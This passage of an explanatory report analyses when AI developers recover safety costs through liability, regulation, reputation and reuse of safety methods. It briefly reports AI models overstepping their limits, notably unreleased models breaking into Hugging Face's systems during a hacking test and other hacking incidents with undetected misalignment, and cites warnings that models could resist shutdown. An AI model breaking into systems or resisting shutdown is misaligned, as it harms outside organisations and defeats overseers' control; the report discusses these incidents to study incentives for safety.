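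In many American states, breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence, while obeying one doesn't prove that a company took enough care. SB 53's effect may therefore go beyond its small penalties. If a developer ignored its published framework and someone was hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the framework as evidence of what the developer thought was reasonable.

Under product liability, victims can win without proving carelessness if the product was defective. For a design defect, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against a chatbot company over a teenager's death.

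The alternative-design test makes cheap safeguards legally important. When Anthropic's filters against weapons instructions were expensive to run, another developer could plausibly have argued that it was reasonable to go without such filters. That argument is much weaker now that they cost so little. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper for one company can therefore raise the legal risk for every company that still refuses to adopt it.

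The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, covers software, including AI systems. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. That could greatly change a developer's incentives. For a $30 billion harm, raising victims' chance of winning from one in four to three in four would lower the developer's break-even point from 20.9 points to 6.9. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose servers a model broke into would have to sue under other law.

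Liability still fails for the worst harms, because a developer can't pay out more than it has and insurance doesn't cover the shortfall. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also told investors that its contractual protections and insurance "may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

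For smaller harms, insurers reward care only if they can tell careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise they charge both the same, and an insured developer has less reason to pay for safety than an uninsured one. This is a real risk while insurers have so little data on AI incidents.

The prospectus may also hurt Anthropic in court, because it weakens the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Anthropic has told investors that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems or resist shutdown. It could still argue that a general warning doesn't mean it foresaw the particular accident.

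### The alignment subsidy

If a model that obeys the law causes fewer lawsuits, the money its developer saves, sometimes called an "alignment subsidy", helps offset the alignment tax. Suppose a model that makes purchases and writes advertisements costs its developer $300 million a year in damages and settlements. Training it to follow the law costs $150 million a year and reduces those payments to $100 million. The subsidy is $200 million, so the developer saves $50 million a year overall, and a selfish company would choose the lawful model.

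*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes what building such a model would involve. One approach is to have an AI system follow the rules that would apply to a person doing the same job, even if they don't legally apply to the system. For instance, a model selling a product would avoid fraud, and a model building a website would respect copyright. The paper favors law mainly for its public legitimacy, since democratic institutions make laws, while companies write the rules for their own models in private.

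The savings can be large where the law makes claims easy to bring. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books. The court held that training on the books was fair use, as Faivre and Cen note, but the company still faced claims over pirated copies. It agreed in 2025 to settle them for $1.5 billion, nearly 11 times the maximum EU fine on the same year's turnover. The potential damages were very large because American copyright law lets authors claim a set range of damages for each work without proving what they lost. Victims of an AI accident usually have to prove their losses, so copyright is an unusually favourable example for the subsidy argument.

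The subsidy is also uncertain because it isn't always clear what counts as lawful. Kolt and colleagues point out that different countries' laws could apply depending on whether one looks at where the system is, where its developer is or where the people it affects are. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly avoid the intent problem by covering conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

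The developer doesn't always get the savings from avoided liability. If its contracts make business customers responsible for what the model does, those customers save the money first, and the developer benefits only if they will pay more for a lawful model. Avoided liability gives developers a good reason to pay for ordinary lawfulness, but a much weaker one to pay for protection against disaster, because victims of catastrophes can collect the smallest share of their losses. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "critical lower bound" and say that it can't replace regulation.

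A legislature can also reward safety directly. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Such a defence rewards safety only if the certificate is hard to get, because an easy one would reduce developers' liability without reducing risk much.

### What compliance costs, and whether it buys safety

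Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting these rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, excluding the cost of verifying compliance. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the Center had wrongly applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI in general.

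Neither estimate is a good guide to what a frontier developer pays. Its paperwork is probably a minor expense compared with safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring. Compliance becomes a large safety cost only if the law, or a framework that the law makes binding, requires a company to hold back a model or rebuild its systems.

Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small companies. The Center for Data Innovation calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or 4 percent of its turnover, to make one high-risk system compliant. The same sum would be about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The EU's maximum fine can also be a larger share of a small company's turnover. It is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of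 €50 million, that is 30 percent. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but the size of the possible fine could still frighten investors.

Legislators have answered this objection by exempting smaller companies from some duties. Under SB 53, only large developers must publish a framework, and developers with revenue below $500 million write a simpler transparency report. This sensibly protects ordinary start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded company could train a very capable model before it has sold anything, and the lighter rules would apply to it when it had the most reason to hurry.

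Faivre and Cen also suggest using taxes to make developers pay for harm. Companies already have staff who handle taxes, so a small firm may not need a new compliance team, and the revenue could pay for regulators' inspections. A tax also doesn't depend on a victim winning in court. However, a tax must apply to something measurable, such as electricity or computation, and neither measures how dangerous a model is. A careful developer would pay as much computation tax as a careless one of the same size, unless the government gave a discount for proven safeguards.

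Compliance could also replace safety work. Staff who could be testing a model may spend their time documenting old tests, and managers may treat a complete file as proof that the model is safe. SB 53 is fairly vulnerable to this problem because a company can write a weak framework and follow it perfectly. Its supporters can answer that publication lets outsiders compare frameworks and that whistleblowers can reveal what companies leave out. These checks help only if customers, journalists or legislators act on what they learn.

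The EU's approach is better because officials can examine the model as well as the documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows them to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. A developer that expects a skilled outsider to test its model has a reason to spend money on its safety. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, so it will have to choose carefully which models to test.

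## When does reputation repay a safety cost?

A developer recovers a safety cost through its reputation when an accident would turn people it depends on against it, and the lost income would exceed the cost of preventing the accident. Studies of other industries suggest that companies lose a lot when they deceive the people they deal with, but little beyond the legal penalty when they harm strangers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, so reputation gives it more reason to protect its customers than to prevent a catastrophe.

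### How a bad reputation costs money

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. The five largest supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company would soon notice if even a few of them lost confidence in it.

Staff can leave too, and recruits can go elsewhere. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI safety. A developer that loses such people has to pay more to replace them or work more slowly.

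Investors may pay less for the company's shares if they expect a safety failure to reduce its profits. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists several ways this could happen, including lawsuits, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

Officials who distrust a developer can investigate it, refuse to buy from it or restrict its products. The law partly governs these decisions, but officials have a lot of discretion and are likely to use it more harshly against a company they think has misled them.

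### Fraud and pollution

The best evidence on the size of these losses comes from share prices. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, a company lost 38 percent of its market value when the news came out.

The researchers divided this loss into three parts. About 24.5 percent corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and 8.8 percent reflected expected legal penalties. They attributed the remaining 66.6 percent to reputation, because customers, suppliers and investors would now offer the company worse terms. A company worth $100 million would lose $38 million, about $25 million of it from damage to its reputation and only $3.3 million from legal penalties.

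The reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes anything else investors learned from the news, such as that the managers were incompetent. The study also covers only companies that were caught. Still, the reputational loss is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty, so such errors would have to be very large to reverse the result.

Pollution produces a very different result. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares also fell, but by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to reputation. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. It compared share-price losses over the two days around the first press report with the fines, which the researchers could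 document in 148 cases.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this finding with the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases. They also found that the average legal penalty had risen but shrunk relative to the companies' market value, so polluters had less to fear from the law as well.

The difference probably arises because fraud harms people who do business with the company. A cheated investor expects to be cheated again, but someone who lives downstream of a factory may never have bought anything from it. The fraud study supports this explanation because it found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises a court would not enforce.

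Frontier developers rely heavily on such promises. A business that gives an AI system access to its files can't inspect the model and has to trust the developer's account of it. If the system leaked those files, the developer could expect losses like those from fraud. If it helped a criminal attack a hospital that wasn't a customer, the losses would be more like those from pollution.

Some accidents fit neither comparison well. If a model breaks into a stranger's servers, customers have reason to worry about their own, whereas a carmaker's pollution of a river gives buyers no reason to doubt its cars. Harm to outsiders should therefore damage a developer's reputation most when it reveals a fault that could also affect customers.

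The earlier example of a six-week delay shows how much depends on which comparison is right. Let R be the future profit that a developer would lose through damaged trust after an accident, not counting fines or damages. Its test for paying a safety cost becomes

$$\Delta p \times (sL + R) > C$$

In the example, the delay costs $1.56 billion and the developer's own share of the harm, sL, is $30 billion. The table uses an assumed company value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's approximate value at its initial public offering (IPO) price.

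| Share of market value lost through reputation | R | Developer's break-even (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with pollution | $0 | 5.2 |
| 1% | $15 billion | 3.5 |
| 5% | $75 billion | 1.5 |
| 25%, as with fraud | $375 billion | 0.39 |

In the first row, reputation adds nothing. In the last row, even a selfish developer would accept the delay for a smaller cut in risk than the 0.52 points society would require. This can happen because the developer loses when customers move to a rival, but society does not.

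### Cruise's robotaxi accident

An accident that hurts a stranger can still ruin a company if officials stop trusting it. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), had such an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

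On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting about the accident. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

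A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

Cruise's fines were small compared with what GM had invested in it. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total, including $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. Press reports put its settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

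The accident doesn't explain all of that loss. Cruise was already losing billions of dollars a year, and GM said it closed the service because expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. But Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public. Its rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so officials evidently blamed Cruise rather than the technology.

Based on the pollution studies, Cruise should have lost little beyond the penalties, since the victim was not a passenger. It lost more because it needed permits to operate, and it had failed to properly inform the officials who issued them. The case is therefore a better argument for honest reporting, which would have cost almost nothing, than for accepting large safety costs. It also applies less directly to AI developers, which generally don't need a permit to release a model in the United States.

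### What the Hugging Face incident cost OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledged on July 21, 2026 that its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

Hugging Face asked for compensation almost immediately. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power. By July 27, OpenAI had agreed to neither. That $100 million is at least six times what the outside experts estimated OpenAI spent on computation to investigate the breach.

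Officials reacted more slowly, and the European Commission had still not fined OpenAI by early December.

Criticism grew as more incidents became public. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" whose websites or services its models might have affected. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, accused the company of being slow to disclose incidents and of using euphemisms, such as "interactions" for attacks. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry, so his reaction is weak evidence of what customers thought.

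OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which told customers the same week that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions. Six weeks after the most prominent AI accident of the year, Anthropic evidently thought fewer restrictions would help it sell its models.

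Nobody has published a figure for customers or revenue that OpenAI lost because of the incident, but indirect evidence suggests that any loss was small. If customers were looking for a safer supplier, Anthropic, the rival best known for safety, should have gained. Instead, its quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent to 45 percent in the three months after June, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter because people disliked several of its models and were impressed by Astra.

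This comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, which could have kept customers who would otherwise have left. Anthropic also had hacking incidents that summer, so a worried customer had no obviously safer alternative. Even so, the response resembles the response to pollution more than to fraud, because critics and officials reacted but most buyers apparently did not.

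### What Anthropic told its investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to describe its own view of these risks in a prospectus for investors, which it published on October 26, 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, and that the company courts business customers by emphasizing safety.

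Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Safak reports. This could be expensive, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the preceding quarter. A developer that fell six months behind would therefore have trouble replacing most of its sales, even if customers admired its caution.

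Anthropic nevertheless expects a return. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a September draft in which the company says it believes that safe and trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". The company also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and it didn't disclose how much it was spending. Investors can't calculate a return from the figure it gave separately, which was that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

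Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't mean the company expects the event to happen. They also want to look like a good investment. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal company. The founders control enough votes to make a sacrifice without other shareholders' consent, but investors who bought the shares can't have learned much about how large a sacrifice the founders would make.

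Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including another company's, "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and a regulatory response that would harm Anthropic's business. It doubted that insurance would cover the largest losses. If Anthropic is right about other companies' incidents, even a perfectly careful developer can't fully protect its own reputation.

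### Shared reputation and free riders

A shared reputation encourages each company to rely on the others' safety spending. Suppose there are five developers, and an accident at any one of them would cost each of the five $20 billion in future profit. One developer can pay $300 million for a safeguard that cuts the chance of such an accident by 1 percentage point. The safeguard would save the five companies an expected $1 billion in total, but only $200 million of that would go to the developer paying for it, so it refuses. The other four would be glad for it to pay, but none has a reason to contribute if the safeguard will be installed anyway.

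NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures.

The American nuclear industry faced this problem after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged confidence in nuclear power generally, and regulators demanded expensive changes at plants whose operators had done nothing wrong. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the aftermath *Hostages of Each Other*.

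The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO gives the results to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, so the managers of a bad plant have to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. These arrangements give a utility a private reason to pay for safety that would otherwise mostly benefit other utilities.

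Safety did improve. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period.

At the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the Commission had shown that it would close a plant. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives left.

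AI developers would find it harder to copy this system. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could teach another utility to run its plant safely without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same buyers, and either might gain from the other's accident, as Waymo may have gained from Cruise's. They also have no American regulator with a comparable power to close an unsafe operation. Confidential inspections and grades could still help, but a bad grade would need to carry a consequence worse than embarrassment.

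### Do investors reward caution?

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on November 30, after Dario Amodei announced a delay in training the company's next model. This rise does not by itself show that investors reward caution.

But Anthropic also joined indexes run by the financial firm MSCI as of that day's close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. This doesn't prove that joining the indexes caused the rise either, because MSCI had announced the change in advance and traders could have bought earlier. Shares can also fall on the day they join an index, as SpaceX's did by nearly 7 percent in July when they joined a different one, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

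Part of the delay was already public. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that the October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Investors who read it should have allowed for most of the cost before November 30. They may have been responding to something else in Amodei's announcement, such as his proposal for laws that would also slow rivals. Unconfirmed rumours also circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

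A 7 percent move was not unusual for this share. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19. They fell below the offer price on November 24, during what *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (2026) describes as a broad sell-off of technology shares. According to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), they reached a low of $73.85 the next day and closed at $121.04 on December 3, a rise of 64 percent in eight days. They gained 8.3 percent on the last day alone.

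Researchers deal with such noise by studying many events. They first subtract the movement that the wider market would explain:

$$AR = R_{\text{share}} - (\alpha + \beta R_{\text{market}})$$

AR is the abnormal return, and the two R terms are the changes in the share price and the market (not the lost profit R used earlier). α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. They then average AR over all the events. If a share typically moves 8 percent a day for unrelated reasons, a single event has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than Anthropic's rise. With 478 independent events, as in the pollution study, the error falls to 8 ÷ √478, or about 0.4 points. Anthropic had also traded for less than two weeks, which is too short to estimate α and β well.

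By contrast, technology shares fell in September after Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development. This doesn't show that investors punish caution, because he was asking the whole industry to slow down, which could reduce sales of chips and data centers, and Anthropic's own shares were not yet trading. A fair test would need many cases in which one developer accepted a safety cost that its rivals avoided.

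### Looking safe and being safe

Developers may earn a good reputation by looking safe, because outsiders can see announcements more easily than risks. The blog Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check that it delayed training its next model, because outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see when training starts. The blog accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic got much more attention for this six-week delay than for holding back its model Mythos for about four months earlier in 2026. If publicity depends so little on how much a developer gives up, a developer that wants a good reputation will choose the safety measures that make the best announcements.

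Companies can also change a promise after they have been praised for it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protection by the time its models needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the promise in a later version of its policy and had defined the dangerous abilities that would require the fourth level. The original promise had also included detailed warning signs, which the newer policy lacked, though few customers would have noticed the difference.

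The Los Angeles Times compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", and notes that Google later paid a $22.5 million penalty over users' privacy. Google continued to grow after the penalty.

A reputation for safety brings closer scrutiny, which makes it harder to maintain through appearances alone. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that the company was not a safe lab. Outside evaluators can add to this scrutiny, but only as far as the company lets them. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had found most informative about the speed of the company's research.

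Amodei argues that visible good practice spreads, even if the company that starts it benefits from the publicity. He calls this a "race to the top". In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some researchers joined Anthropic because of this work, and he encouraged them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Other companies then built their own interpretability teams.

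A reputation for safety more plausibly helps a developer through recruiting than through advertising, because researchers know the field and soon see how a company behaves. They can also withdraw their support, as Coxon did by resigning. But staff don't always get their way. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, named commercial pressure as one reason developers keep going despite believing their technology could cause human extinction.

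The practices that have spread so far are also fairly cheap. Other leading developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and an interpretability team costs little compared with a frontier model. A rival that copied a six-week delay would give up far more, and it might be able to attract the same researchers with higher pay instead. Amodei acknowledged in the interview that Anthropic loses its advantage when others copy it, though he thought the result was good for the industry. A more successful race to the top therefore gives the first company less time to recover its costs through recruiting.

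## Over what period does a safety cost pay for itself?

Research that makes a heavily used safeguard cheaper can pay for itself within months, but a delay may never do so, because waiting alone produces nothing that later models can use. For most other safety costs, the payback period depends on how many generations of models the method remains useful for, which nobody knows in advance.

### Spreading a cost over later models

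Accountants use the word amortisation for spreading a one-off cost over everything that benefits from it. Suppose a safety method costs F to develop, n models use it, and each of them also has a recurring cost of v. The cost per model is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

Suppose a safety method has a one-time cost F of $500 million and a recurring cost v of $100 million per model. The method costs $600 million if it serves only one model, but an average of $150 million per model if it serves ten. Using it on more models can't reduce the $100 million recurring cost of each.

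A developer doesn't know n when it pays for the research. If a method has a probability q of surviving each new generation, it serves the first model for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of uses is

$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

If a safety method costs F = $500 million to develop and v = $100 million to apply to each model, the period over which it pays for itself depends on q, the probability that it still works on the next model. A developer can expect to use the method on 2 models when q is 0.5 and on 10 when q is 0.9. If the developer pays F again whenever a method fails, it spends an average of F(1 − q) + v per model, which is $350 million at q = 0.5 and $150 million at q = 0.9. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected uses from 5 to 10, which reduces research spending per model as much as halving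 F would.

Later uses can also be worth more than the first. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, a rate of doubling every six months. If a new generation of models also arrived every six months, a method that cut computing costs by a fixed percentage would save twice as much with each generation. At q = 0.5, the doubled saving would exactly offset the halved chance that the method still worked. Such growth can't last long, but while it does, counting the models a durable method works on understates its value.

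### A payback example

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on inference. A filter that adds 23.7 percent to this, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, costs $2.37 billion a year. One that adds 1 percent, like the company's later system, costs $100 million. The cheaper filter saves about $2.3 billion a year, though this figure is uncertain because Anthropic measured the two percentages on different models. At that rate, research that cost $500 million would pay for itself in under three months, so the developer would recover the money even if the method didn't work on the next generation of models.

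The $500 million is an assumption, but Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the $10 billion. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026. At the second quarter's rate, that is no more than about $6 billion a year. The saving would then be about $1.4 billion a year, and the payback period between four and five months. Filtering free and internal use as well would shorten that period.

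This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise have run the expensive filter. A developer that would have run no filter saves nothing, so it has to justify the cost by the harm it prevents. The research benefits such a developer by making affordable a safeguard it would previously have refused. Over two years, the research and the cheap filter together cost $700 million, which would be worth paying if they cut the probability of a $300 billion harm by 0.23 percentage points. The expensive filter would cost $4.74 billion over the same period and would need to cut that probability by 1.6 points.

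### What lengthens or shortens the useful period

Sharing a method increases the number of models that use it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced a free tool that automatically trains models out of failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If five developers each use a shared method on the same number of models, the research cost per model falls to a fifth. But the developer that paid for the research still bears all of F, so sharing improves society's return much more than that developer's.

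Security systems should stay useful for fairly long, because a locked-down network protects any model stored on it, however that model was trained. They become outdated mainly as attackers improve, and attackers now include AI models. Developers may have to rebuild a system that could contain one generation of models before it can contain the next.

Customers' trust can last too. A developer whose earlier models behaved well can probably sell riskier uses sooner, such as letting an AI system make payments unattended rather than just draft emails. That advantage lasts until a serious accident. If the chance of one is 10 percent per generation, the advantage lasts ten generations on average, the same as a method with q = 0.9.

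A safety method is useful for less time if it doesn't carry over to new kinds of model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. On small, openly available models, the agents' best method closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the stronger model could achieve. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the test may have been too limited, since it tried only one idea. Still, a developer that had budgeted for ten uses of the method would have greatly overestimated how often it could use it.

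A method can also stop working without anyone noticing, while a developer still relies on it. After its models' hacking incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the permitted limits.

Some safety work, such as testing a particular model before release, benefits only that model, so the developer has to recover the cost while the model still sells. That period is short, since models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. A $300 million testing programme costs $50 million a month if the model stays competitive for six months, and $100 million a month if a rival overtakes it after three.

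### Why delay is different

A six-week delay to one model doesn't benefit later models unless the developer uses the time to build something lasting, such as a secure computing system. If the developer never catches up, every later model is also six weeks late, so the burden repeats with each model instead of being divided among them. If each of eight models needed its own six-week delay, the delays would add up and the last model would arrive nearly a year late.

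The loss may also compound when models help build their successors. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Better models speed up research throughout, so half of the progress happens in the last three months. On a capability scale from 0 at the start of the period to 100 at the end, the same six-week delay leaves a developer about 2 points behind in month 3 and 33 points behind in month 18, according to Gan's formula.

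Growing computing power partly offsets this. In the same model, a developer that halves the share of computation it spends on capability research finishes 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months without growth in computation. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the developer does. That is optimistic for a company that pays for chips out of revenue, because a long delay would leave it with less money for them.

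Slowing down can increase the danger if the developer doesn't use the extra time for effective safety work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a rule that reserves most computation for customers and safety work and makes development finish a year late. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed for longer to each dangerous model during development.

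### Safety work now, or on stronger models later

Both of Gan's papers ask when that work should happen. In his model, a developer divides its computation between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the risk from every later model. The chance of catastrophe per month, if it hasn't happened yet, is roughly

$$\lambda = (h + k \times \text{pace}) \times e^{-S}$$

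Here h is the monthly danger of running the current model, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to S halves the risk.

Gan starts with a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent at full speed. The group judged that strict oversight could lower this to 40 percent. Gan treats that oversight as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. He finds that a month of research, using 5 percent of the developer's computation, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later risk. Nobody has measured this effect, so his figures depend on one group's judgments.

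The value of a one-month pause for safety work is approximately

$$mA - w$$

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total risk still ahead, and w is the risk of running the current model while waiting. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the pause removes about 0.117 of the 1.386. The value falls over time and turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

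That favors early work, but it assumes that safety research never gets more productive and that its results never go out of date. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the computation normally used for capability research goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Cut in risk if the pause starts at once (points) | Cut in risk at the best start (points) |
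|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, where stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even there, starting at once gets most of the benefit. How long early knowledge stays useful matters more than when the work starts, since losing half of that knowledge lowers the result by about 16 points in the third row, while choosing a poor month lowers it by 3 in the fourth.

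A developer can also do more safety work early without pausing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan limits how much service customers may lose and compares ways to schedule safety work within that limit. Raising safety's share of computation from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout the period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Starting with more than a third of computation and gradually cutting back lowers it to 51 percent, with the same loss of service. The early phase lasts for most of the period in calendar time, though, because safety's share doesn't fall back to 5 percent until about month 15.

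Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the 18 months to reverse this advice. The advice also relies on Gan's assumption that how much researchers learn depends on the share of computation devoted to safety, not the total amount. If researchers learn more from larger experiments, later work has an advantage, because the same share provides more computation with each passing month. Gan finds that this could cancel one reason for starting early. The others would remain, since early knowledge protects more models and customers lose less when the models they give up are weaker.

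Taking the extra computation from customers reduces service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. Under his standard assumptions, Gan finds that some of it should come from capability research if that research uses more than 64 percent of a developer's computation. He argues that Anthropic is probably above this level, because at least 73 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the research share could be below 64 percent. Whether research should contribute also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, so this result is weaker than Gan's results on timing.

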